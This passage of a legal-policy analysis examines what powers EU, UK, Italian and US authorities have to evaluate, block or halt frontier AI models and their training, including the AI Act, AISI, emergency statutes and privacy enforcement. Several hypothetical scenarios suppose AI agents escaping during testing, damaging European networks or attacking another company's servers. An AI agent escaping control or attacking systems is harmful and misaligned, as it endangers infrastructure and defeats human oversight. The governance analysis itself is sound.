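While the company trains a new model, the Commission can demand information about the old one and evaluate it. The Commission can also ask about the new model, but the company can resist questions that have no bearing on whether the old one complies. Questions about shared servers are easier to justify, because the company has a duty to protect the infrastructure behind the model it sells. The Commission has no clear power to order the company to stop the run. It could fine the company for breaches involving the old model or for false answers. It could also fine the company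 for failing to notify it of the new model, if it can show that the company intended to sell that model in Europe.

The position would change if the company were developing the new model from the old one instead of starting again. Under the approach in the Commission's guidelines, the extra training would count as part of the life of a model already on the market. If an evaluation raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU, the Commission could request mitigation under Article 93, such as stronger barriers around the training environment. It might also ask the company to pause training until those barriers were in place. The company would invoke Article 2(8) and argue that a pause was disproportionate. Such a request is the nearest thing in the AI Act to a power over training, but no EU court is known to have ruled on one.

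The company then finishes the new model and gives it to its researchers in Texas. Even Pistillo's argument about internal systems does not clearly help the Commission, because the company is not using the system in the Union. If the Texas researchers sent the system's results to colleagues in Paris, the Act's rules on AI systems might apply, since they cover foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU. But those rules mostly concern particular practices and high-risk uses, and sharing the results would not necessarily place the underlying model on the market.

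The Commission would have a better case if the Paris staff used the system directly. It could demand the company's risk assessment for the new model, evaluate the model and threaten a fine, but the company could reasonably argue that recital 97's exception for internal processes applies. A request to withdraw the model from the EU would probably cut off only the Paris office. The Commission could try to influence the work in Texas by asking the company to mitigate a risk to Europe, though it would first have to win the argument about internal use.

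If an agent escaped during this period and damaged European networks, the Commission might point to *Intel v Commission* (2017), in which the Court of Justice accepted that EU competition law can apply to conduct abroad with foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. This precedent is only partly useful because the AI Act defines its scope mainly by where companies supply or use AI, and harm in Europe does not by itself place a model on the European market. Laws against hacking would still apply, since Article 2(8) excludes research only from the AI Act.

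Finally, the company decides to sell the new model in Europe. Once the model is on sale, the company must comply with Article 55, and the Commission can ask how it dealt with risks during training and months of internal use. The Commission can also evaluate the model, request its withdrawal and fine the company for an inadequate assessment. Acting on the day before the launch would be harder. The Commission could try an interim measure under the July rules, but that requires apparent evidence of an infringement, and most of the provider's duties would not have started. A missing notification might count as an infringement. The Commission would still need to show a risk of serious damage, perhaps from the company's own test results, and to defend the July rules in court.

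### Releasing the model everywhere except Europe

The company could instead sell the new model in the United States and Asia but block customers in the EU. As long as it did not supply or use the model in Europe, the Commission would have no clear basis for evaluating the model, requesting its withdrawal or fining the company over it. The old model would still be subject to the Act, and the maximum fine for a breach involving it might rise, because Article 101 bases the maximum on worldwide turnover, which includes sales of the new model.

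The company would have to enforce the block seriously. If a few Europeans got around it by disguising their location, that would probably not count as placing the model on the EU market, but the Commission could treat the block as a pretence if the company knew it was useless. The block would also fail if the company published the weights, since anyone in Europe could download them. A licence that clearly excluded the EU might still protect the original developer legally. Under the Commission's guidelines, a business that ignored such an exclusion and used the model in a product it sold in Europe would itself become the model's provider. That business might not know enough about the training to carry out the duties in Article 55.

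A developer could also use the new model to train a smaller one for European customers. The Commission could then demand information about the smaller model's training and argue that the larger model was essential to a product on the EU market. That would be one of the stronger cases for applying the Act to internal use, particularly if the company's European staff used the larger model for this training. If they did not, the company would argue that it had put the larger model into service only in Texas.

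According to Inside IT, Virkkunen told the German press agency dpa in October that a company should not put a system on the market if it considers the system very dangerous. A developer could follow this advice and still use the system for research in Texas, where the Commission has the least power over it.

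## The United Kingdom: an evaluator without powers, and the emergency statutes

The United Kingdom left the EU before the Union adopted the AI Act, and as of December 2026 Parliament is not publicly known to have passed a binding AI statute. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, reported in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the country lacks a legislative framework for frontier AI. Among ten specific gaps, it listed the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment and insufficient controls on training and internal use. Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to the governing Labour Party, so ministers can't easily dismiss its findings as an opposition complaint.

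The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. If AISI found a model too dangerous to release, ministers would have to look for a power to block it in laws that Parliament passed to deal with floods, company takeovers and social media.

### What AISI can do with its findings

The government founded AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that it has more than 100 technical specialists. That is about three times Rasser's estimate for CAISI, its American counterpart. AISI tests what models can do, for example in hacking or biology, and how well their safeguards hold. It can publish its results, report weaknesses to the developer and advise ministers.

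Developers give AISI access voluntarily, much as they do CAISI. In 2025 the government signed legally non-binding memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Voluntary access can still be extensive. OpenAI reported that year that it had let AISI test its safeguards against biological misuse, using unpublished details of their design and versions of its models with some protections removed. AISI sent back more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI decided how to respond to them.

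The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will get access to a model before release, that the company will disclose incidents, or that any action will follow when the company and the government disagree about the model's safety. The last problem would remain even if AISI had perfect access. If its tests showed that a model could break into well-defended company networks, AISI could warn the developer and ministers but could not delay the release.

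AISI cannot block a release, and neither can ministers unless another statute gives them the power. In an October speech reported in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". This was only a request. He also promised to "use every power at our disposal", which leaves open how many powers the government has.

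Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would make the voluntary agreements binding and give the institute independence from ministers. As far as is publicly known, the government has not introduced a bill in Parliament to do either.

One good reason to hesitate is that AISI relies on companies' trust for its information, and a company that expects its test results to be used against its product may share less. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. A legal right to test models would make AISI less dependent on goodwill. It would work best on companies that want British customers, since a developer with no business in the country could ignore a demand for access.

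### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The nearest thing to AI legislation before Parliament in 2026 was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would update the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which require operators of services such as energy, water, transport and health to protect their computer systems, and extend these duties to large data centres. The government introduced the bill in November 2025, and the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026. It finished its committee stage in the House of Lords in September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. By early December it was not publicly known to have become law. Much of it would also need further regulations to take effect.

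Clause 43 would let a minister direct a regulated company to do, or not do, specified things when a threat to its network and information systems puts national security at risk. As introduced, the bill set a maximum penalty for disobedience of £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A minister could plausibly use this clause to make an electricity company disconnect an AI agent that had started to behave strangely. It would be harder to use against a data centre that was itself secure but hosted a model that helped criminals attack someone else, because the clause covers threats to the regulated company's own systems.

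Parliament might not see every direction in full. In the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Seventh sitting) Debate* (Parallel Parliament, 2026), the Conservative MP Ben Spencer complained that the minister had assured him that Parliament could scrutinise even redacted directions, and had then written a letter that said "something slightly different".

It is uncertain whether the bill covers AI developers. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the digital services the bill regulates. According to the explanatory note in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), the amendment is meant to find out whether the existing definition includes large language models and chatbots. Peers often use such amendments to get an answer from a minister, so hers shows that the definition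 is unclear, not that it excludes chatbots.

The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a much more direct power. His amendment would allow regulations giving a minister "last-resort powers" in an AI emergency, according to the text in *Alex Sobel's amendment*, published by ControlAI, which campaigns for controls on advanced AI. The minister could order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems that it used or deployed. Unlike most of the proposals in Washington, this could stop a training run, but only one in Britain, and frontier developers do most of their training elsewhere. The amendment is not known to have succeeded.

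The government has proposed two additions of its own. In August it floated a power to stop essential services from buying from risky suppliers (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience*). Applied to an AI developer, this power would resemble the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, and the developer could still sell to everyone else.

The other addition, a new clause on AI, followed on 19 October. Descriptions of it differ widely. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with detailed rules and consultation to come later. In the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argues that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in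 the world, make them test their models and punish those that refused. On her reading, a foreign developer could become a "critical supplier" as soon as a British energy company or data centre used its model.

The clause could plausibly extend as far as Smith suggests, because the bill allows regulators to designate critical suppliers. But even the powers she describes only allow inspections and mandatory tests. A developer that tested its model, reported alarming results and released it anyway would have complied. The clause would help AISI most by making access compulsory for some companies, which the voluntary memoranda cannot do.

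### The Civil Contingencies Act

Ministers who wanted a general power to forbid something at short notice would have to use Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets the government make emergency regulations containing almost anything an Act of Parliament could contain. No government is known to have used this power.

The King makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the King's formal order would cause serious delay. Both routes require an "emergency", which section 19 defines as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the United Kingdom, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to its security. The event can happen abroad. Damage to human welfare covers a closed list of harms, including loss of life, damage to property, and disruption of energy supplies, communications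 or health services.

Section 21 then sets three conditions:

- the emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur;
- new provision is necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect of it;
- the need for that provision is urgent.

Ministers can still use the Act when another law provides a suitable power, if relying on that law would risk serious delay or might not be effective enough. This rule matters little for frontier AI, because there is hardly any other law to rely on.

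Emergency regulations can prohibit "specified activities", a term wide enough to cover supplying or running a model. They can allow the government to requisition or confiscate property, with or without compensation, so ministers could take control of a data centre. They can also amend other Acts, though not the Human Rights Act. Each provision must be proportionate to the emergency. The maximum prison sentence for breaking the regulations is three months, compared with 20 years under US export-control law.

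The regulations lapse after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones if the conditions still hold. Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. If Parliament is in recess, it must be recalled. A company can ask a court to quash the regulations, because they rank below an Act of Parliament even when they amend one.

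A feared harm from an unreleased model might qualify under the Act, which requires a situation that threatens serious damage. The damage need not be certain or have begun. A cracked dam, for example, threatens serious damage before any water escapes. Ministers could argue that the release of a model able to disable power grids is an event of this kind, and that it is "about to occur" once a launch date has been announced.

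The developer would reply that a product launch harms nobody. Damage would follow only if someone misused the model, got around its safeguards and defeated the defences of a real electricity network. Each step makes it harder to say that an emergency is about to occur. A test on a simulated network would show what the model could do, but it would be weaker evidence that anyone was about to use it for an attack. The government's case would be far stronger if a known group had already tried to use an earlier model for such an attack, or if the model had escaped during testing.

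A judge would probably not decide the question from scratch. Under the Act, the person making the regulations must be "satisfied" that the conditions hold, and British courts tend to give ministers wide discretion on national security. A detailed AISI report would help the government here, perhaps more than anywhere else in British law, though a report that hedged its conclusions would help the developer.

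Urgency may be the harder condition to meet, because Parliament can legislate fast. On Saturday 12 April 2025 it met specially to pass the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act, which became law that day and let ministers take control of the blast furnaces at Scunthorpe. In 2020 ministers relied on public-health law and a new Coronavirus Act instead of the Civil Contingencies Act, partly because they thought they had known about the threat for too long to use emergency powers. A government with two weeks' notice of a dangerous model would face the same difficulty. It would do better to ask Parliament for a short Act, which would not expire after 30 days and which no British court could quash.

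### Investment, export and online-safety law

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or impose conditions on deals that threaten national security. They can freeze a deal with an interim order while they investigate. The Act applies only when someone acquires control of a company or an asset, and assets include software, algorithms and trade secrets. The first deal that ministers blocked, in 2022, was a licence rather than a takeover. It would have let a Chinese company use the University of Manchester's vision-sensing technology.

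This would give ministers power over a British laboratory that wanted to sell itself, or license its weights, to a buyer they distrusted. That power does not fit an ordinary launch. A business customer arguably acquires a right to use the software when it subscribes, but ministers would then have to find a national security risk in each customer's acquisition, and the Act exempts people who acquire assets for private purposes. A developer that trains a model on its own computers acquires nothing from anyone, so ministers would have no transaction to examine.

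UK export controls are poorly suited to blocking most frontier models. The Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers require a licence to send goods, software or technology out of the country, but an American model on sale in Britain is coming in. A 1939 statute allows controls on imports, but only of goods, a term that hardly fits answers delivered over the internet. Britain also has no general rule like the American one on deemed exports, so an order could not keep a developer's foreign staff in London from using a model the way the June order did in the United States.

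Google DeepMind is the exception, because it is American-owned but has its headquarters in London. If its engineers sent model weights to colleagues in California, they would be transferring software or technology abroad. The closest entry on the control list covers software specially designed to create or deliver tools for breaking into computers, which a general-purpose model is not. Ministers could add model weights to the list by order. This would hinder work that DeepMind shares between the two countries, but the company could still continue in either one alone.

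The Online Safety Act 2023 provides the best means of cutting off a foreign service. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can ask a court to order payment companies to stop dealing with a service, or internet providers and app stores to block it. But these powers depend on a breach of duties that mainly concern illegal content and the protection of children, and a chatbot's ability to find flaws in a power station's software is not illegal content.

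The Act also covers only certain services, mainly those where users share content and those that search the web. Some chatbots fall outside both categories. In January 2026 Ofcom could investigate X over sexual images made with its chatbot Grok because people were sharing them on a social network. The following month, the government said it would bring all chatbots under the duties on illegal content. That would protect users of the chatbots not yet covered, but it would not give Ofcom grounds to inspect a model during training or to forbid its release because of its capabilities. The data-protection regulator has separate powers, which depend on how a developer handles personal data.

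### A US model due out in two weeks

Suppose an American developer gives AISI early access to a model that it plans to release in two weeks. AISI concludes that any user who got past the model's safeguards could use it to shut down a national power grid. The developer thinks the safeguards are good enough and refuses to delay the release.

AISI would already have told the developer what it found, and ministers would probably call the company's chief executive next. They would also call Washington, where the White House could ask for a delay, as it did with GPT-5.6, or the Commerce Department could send an export-control letter. Such a letter would cut off British users along with other foreigners, which is what ministers want in this case. Only American pressure could also keep the model off the market in the rest of the world. Britain would be relying on another government's judgement and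 on an American power whose legal basis is doubtful.

If Washington declined to help, ministers could ask Parliament to pass an Act in one day, or they could make emergency regulations. If they made regulations on the first day, the developer could argue that nothing was about to happen, and the regulations would expire about two weeks after the launch. If they waited until the tenth day, the case for urgency would be stronger and the ban would last until about 25 days after the launch, but Parliament might still be debating it when the model came out. To keep the ban in force after that, ministers would have to make new regulations every month and show each time that the emergency continued.

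The text could forbid anyone to supply the model to people in the United Kingdom. It would bind the developer's British subsidiary, along with cloud companies, app stores and British businesses that had built products on the model. It could also order internet providers to block the service if the developer ignored the ban. OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London, so a British court could reach their staff and property there. A developer with no staff or property in the country could ignore the threat of prosecution, and blocking would be the only practical sanction.

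The ban could also stop UK data centres from running the model. By itself, that would achieve little, because the developer could serve British customers from computers in Ireland or Virginia. It would matter more if the developer were about to publish the weights. Ministers could forbid British data centres from hosting copies, but they could not stop people from downloading them and could not recall copies held abroad.

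None of this would affect the training, because the model is nearly finished, it was trained in another country, and emergency regulations have to specify the parts of the United Kingdom where they apply. The developer could keep using the model internally and start training its successor. If it had rented a British data centre for part of that work, ministers could shut down or requisition the site, and the developer would lose whatever it could not move. A run that DeepMind directed from London would be more exposed, because regulations could forbid its staff there to work on the run even if all the chips were in the United States. Alphabet would then have to hand the work to engineers elsewhere.

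So an order would mostly affect UK users' access, and it is not obvious that this would make the country safer. A criminal in another country could still use the model to attack the British grid, while the engineers defending the grid would lose access to it. Smith makes a similar point about the serious flaw in PHP, a programming language used by most websites, which came to light in October with the help of OpenAI's tools. A sensible ban would therefore exempt the National Cyber Security Centre and a list of approved companies, as Lutnick did for Mythos 5. Such a ban would still protect people from domestic misuse and from agents that went wrong on British computers.

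Ministers would also have to consider how a ban would affect access to later models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. A ban might persuade more developers to release in Britain last, or to stop giving AISI early access. Ministers might accept that risk to prevent a catastrophe, but they would be much less willing to accept it in response to a warning that could turn out to be wrong.

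They might make better use of the two weeks by using the model to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own systems. In two government pilots, frontier AI has already helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to the Cabinet Office. This needs no new law, but the developer would have to agree to let the government use the model for defence as well as testing.

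## Data protection, consumer protection and court orders

In spring 2023 Italy's privacy regulator took ChatGPT off the Italian market within days, using a 2016 law that does not mention AI. Regulators like this one can act without a frontier AI statute, and some have made companies delete models. But a privacy or consumer regulator must first find fault with how a company handled people's data or dealt with its customers, and a court can act only when someone with a legal grievance brings a claim.

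### Italy's order against ChatGPT

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies that process personal data while offering services to people in the EU, wherever the companies are based. Processing means almost anything done with information about identifiable people, including training a model on it. Article 58(2)(f) lets a national data-protection authority limit processing temporarily or permanently, or ban it. A chatbot has to process what its users type, so a ban on processing their data effectively bans the service.

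On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and may have exposed the names, email addresses and partial card details of paying subscribers. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, opened an investigation after reading about the bug in the press, and soon extended it well beyond the bug. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists the authority's four findings: OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, had no proper legal basis for training on it, gave inaccurate information about people, and did not check whether users were at least 13.

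The Garante's president signed the order alone on 30 March under an emergency procedure. The order would lapse unless the four-member board confirmed it within a month (Il Foglio, 2023), and the board confirmed it on 8 April. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. The Garante first asked the company for information on 4 April, after the service had gone offline in Italy.

OpenAI did not resist. Sam Altman wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder (2023), and OpenAI blocked users in Italy. Its executives met the board by video on 5 April. Six days later the authority set nine conditions, listed in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, and promised to suspend the ban once OpenAI had met the first seven. OpenAI had to:

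- publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training;
- let people object to its use of data about them that it had obtained elsewhere;
- let people correct false information about themselves, or have it erased if correction was technically impossible;
- show users the privacy notice before they registered;
- stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead;
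- let users opt out of such training if it chose legitimate interest;
- ask users their age.

The last two conditions, a plan for proper age verification and a publicity campaign, had later deadlines.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April 2023, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023). OpenAI had chosen legitimate interest as its legal basis for processing personal data. It was still researching how to correct false statements, so it offered a form for requesting deletion.

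No other authority has taken a leading chatbot off a national market so quickly and then set out so clearly how it could return. But OpenAI met the conditions with notices, forms and a question about age. The conditions did not require it to retrain a model or limit a model's abilities, and GPT-4, which then powered the paid version, returned with its abilities unchanged. OpenAI is not known to have interrupted any training because of the order.

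### The fine and the Irish office

The investigation continued, and in November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had begun training without first identifying a legal basis for it. It also objected to the publicity campaign. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024*, OpenAI had bought newspaper space and arranged an interview with its technology chief without agreeing the content with the Garante, although the ninth condition required it to do so. The Garante ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

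On 18 March 2026, Rome's court of first instance annulled the Garante's decision because the Garante was the wrong authority to make it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company with a main office in the EU normally answers to the data protection authority of the country where that office is located for processing that affects several countries. OpenAI had no EU office when ChatGPT launched, so any national authority could act. But by 15 February 2024 the Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, and the judge held that the Garante should then have sent the pending case to the Irish authority. She did not decide whether OpenAI had trained its models lawfully, and the case did not cover the 2023 ban.

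For a developer with an office in Ireland, the Irish Data Protection Commission now holds most of the power to block a product under the GDPR. As an exception, Article 66 lets any authority concerned take urgent provisional measures in its own country for up to three months. Italy's authority, the Garante, could therefore probably repeat its 2023 block of ChatGPT in an emergency, but it would need the other European authorities for a lasting block.

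### The block on DeepSeek

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has no office in the EU, so the Garante did not have to defer to another EU country's data protection authority. On 28 January 2025 it asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data. The company replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, that the GDPR did not apply to it, and that it had removed its app from Italian app stores. On 30 January the Garante's board imposed a "definitive" limitation on processing the data of people in Italy, effective immediately. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, DeepSeek's privacy policy was incomplete and only in English, it stored users' data in China without the required safeguards, and it had not appointed an EU representative. Disobeying the order could lead to fines and criminal penalties.

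The order had little practical effect. Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that people who already had the app could still use it and that the website remained open. The Garante wrote to an association of internet providers about the breach but could not require them to block the site. Italian law lets other authorities order such blocks for pirated football and illegal betting, but not for breaches of privacy law. The Garante told Longo that without this power "it becomes impossible to enforce our measures".

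DeepSeek's website still worked on 10 December 2025, when officials from Italy's competition and consumer authority messaged the chatbot and received a reply. The authority, AGCM (2025), was investigating whether DeepSeek had warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false. Six days later it closed the case in return for commitments, including warnings and terms of use in Italian, even though another Italian authority had told DeepSeek to stop handling Italians' data.

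DeepSeek also promised AGCM that it would filter its training data more carefully and use reinforcement learning to reduce false answers. A consumer regulator therefore obtained a promise about training itself, but it was vague and would be hard for AGCM to check from Italy.

The two cases probably differ more because of the companies than because of the law. OpenAI sold subscriptions and wanted to stay in Europe. DeepSeek offered a free service in Italy, had no staff there, and publishes its model weights, which blocking its website would not affect.

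### Deleting a model in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. It has sometimes required a company to destroy a model as well as the data used to build it. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces this remedy to the Cambridge Analytica case of 2019.

The clearest example is Everalbum, which made a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company switched on face recognition automatically for most users, who could not turn it off. It also alleged that Everalbum promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts, but kept them. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had 90 days to delete any models or algorithms it had developed "in whole or in part" with users' face data. Perez points out that if Everalbum had deleted only the photos, it would have kept the face-recognition model, which was the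 reason it collected the photos.

An order with the words "in whole or in part" would be drastic for a frontier developer. The developer cannot reliably remove one dataset's influence from finished weights, so it might have to delete the model and train it again. Everalbum agreed to its order, but a company with billions of dollars at stake would fight. The FTC would also struggle to check that no copies survived, and in Everalbum's case it relied on a sworn statement from the company.

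Ordering a company to delete a model is poorly suited to preventing a disaster, because the FTC acts after the company has broken the law and usually after the model exists. The FTC did not need to show that Everalbum's model was dangerous, and it could not have ordered the deletion of a far more dangerous model if the developer had used lawful data and made honest promises to its customers.

The FTC has some power to act earlier. It can ask a court to stop a company that is about to break the law, and a practice can be unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid. The agency might argue that releasing a model with safeguards known to be broken meets that definition. Such a case would be novel, and the current leadership seems unlikely to bring it. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* explains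 that the agency withdrew a 2024 order against an AI writing tool and now wants evidence of consumer harm before it calls a practice unfair. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador described deletion orders as among "the more extreme measures".

### What the UK Information Commissioner can stop

The Information Commissioner enforces the UK's version of the GDPR. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, the Commissioner can serve a company that has broken data-protection law with an enforcement notice, which can ban all of its processing of personal data or only one kind. The Commissioner could therefore order a developer to stop collecting people's data unlawfully, stop training on it, or stop running a chatbot that misuses what people type.

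A company does not normally have to comply with a notice while it appeals to a tribunal, but in an urgent case the Commissioner can require it to comply after 24 hours. A company that ignores a notice risks a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

In October 2023 the Commissioner threatened to use this power against My AI, a chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, because Snap, which owns the app, appeared not to have properly assessed the risks to users' privacy, particularly children's. Snap redid the assessment, and the Commissioner closed the case in May 2024 without stopping the chatbot. A minister could not rely on this power to stop a model capable of attacking the electricity grid, because its developer might have handled personal data properly.

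### When a court would grant an injunction

A private claimant might go directly to court. In US federal court, it needs standing, meaning an actual or imminent injury of its own that the defendant causes and a court order could remedy. It also needs a legal claim, such as breach of contract, trespass or copyright infringement. Hugging Face could probably have met both requirements if it had wanted an order keeping OpenAI's agents off its servers. An author could sue a developer for copying their books for training. State attorneys general can sue under their own states' laws.

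Someone who only fears a catastrophe is in a much weaker position. Two men sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, because they thought it might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit held that their speculative fear of future harm did not give them standing.

A claimant with standing would still have to act before the release, and a trial can take years. It would therefore ask for a preliminary injunction, which applies until the court decides the case. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court required the claimant to show four things:

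- it is likely to win the case;
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction;
- the balance of hardships favours it;
- an injunction is in the public interest.

In *Winter*, environmental groups wanted the Navy to limit sonar exercises off California because the noise could injure whales. The lower courts had required only a possibility of irreparable harm. The Supreme Court found that standard too lenient and ruled for the Navy.

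A catastrophe caused by a frontier model would be irreparable, but the claimant would have to show that it was likely. If credible experts put the chance that a release will kill 10,000 people at 5%, the expected loss is 500 lives, which would be ample reason for a safety regulator to act. A judge applying *Winter* could accept that estimate and still refuse the injunction, because a 5% chance does not make the harm likely. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, sometimes relaxes the requirement to show likely success on the merits when the hardships tip sharply towards the claimant, but the claimant must still show that irreparable harm is likely.

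The claimant would also have trouble getting evidence, since the developer holds the most important test results. Private claimants must normally provide security to cover the developer's losses if the injunction is later found to have been wrongly granted, and few could afford enough to cover the delay of a frontier model. The federal government does not have to provide security, but its agencies must generally meet the same four requirements for an injunction unless Congress has set a different test.

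An injunction is most plausible after an attack by a developer's agents, if the developer plans to run the same agents again without fixing the problem. The first attack would be good evidence that a second was likely. But a judge would probably fit the order to the claimant's injury, for example by requiring the developer to isolate the agents. An order to abandon the training run would be much harder to justify if isolation was enough to protect the claimant.

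### The deepwater-drilling moratorium

Courts also review precautionary halts that governments order. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed eleven workers and started a huge spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The Interior Department responded with a six-month moratorium on deepwater drilling. Hornbeck, which supplied vessels to the rigs, challenged the moratorium, and in June a federal judge in New Orleans blocked it. Perez quotes him calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters". The judge objected that the department had treated every deepwater rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that exploded.

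The department withdrew the moratorium and issued a second one with much the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in 2013 because his injunction covered only the first moratorium. By then the moratorium was long over. Rigs had left the Gulf, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

If a government halted all frontier training because one company's agents had escaped, the other developers could make Hornbeck's argument. The government would do better to target one model and cite that model's test results. The judge in Hornbeck's case demanded specific reasons even though eleven people had died and the well was still leaking, so a government acting on a forecast alone should expect at least as much scrutiny.

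The case is more encouraging for a government on timing, because the government could replace a blocked order faster than the courts could settle the dispute. But the Interior Department already had statutory power to suspend drilling, and the judge faulted only how it had used that power. A department that tried to halt AI training would first have to find a comparable statutory power.

### Unlawful data and dangerous abilities

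Data-protection law comes closest to blocking training when the developer has no right to use the data. In August 2024 the Irish authority asked the High Court in Dublin to stop X from training its Grok models on Europeans' public posts. X agreed within days to suspend its use of the disputed posts and later made the commitment permanent. In December the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, advised that an authority could order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed data if milder measures were not enough.

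In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused a consumer group's urgent request to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. Its preliminary view was that Meta had a legitimate interest in using the posts and had given people a way to object.

X could keep training Grok on other data, and Meta would have had the same option if it had lost. Such an order might delay a run by months or make it much more expensive if the disputed data were hard to replace, although it would not prevent the developer from building an equally capable model with data it was entitled to use. The European Commission can cite systemic risk when it requests a model's withdrawal under Article 93 of the AI Act, but a privacy or consumer regulator cannot stop a training run on the ground that the model is becoming too good at hacking or designing viruses.
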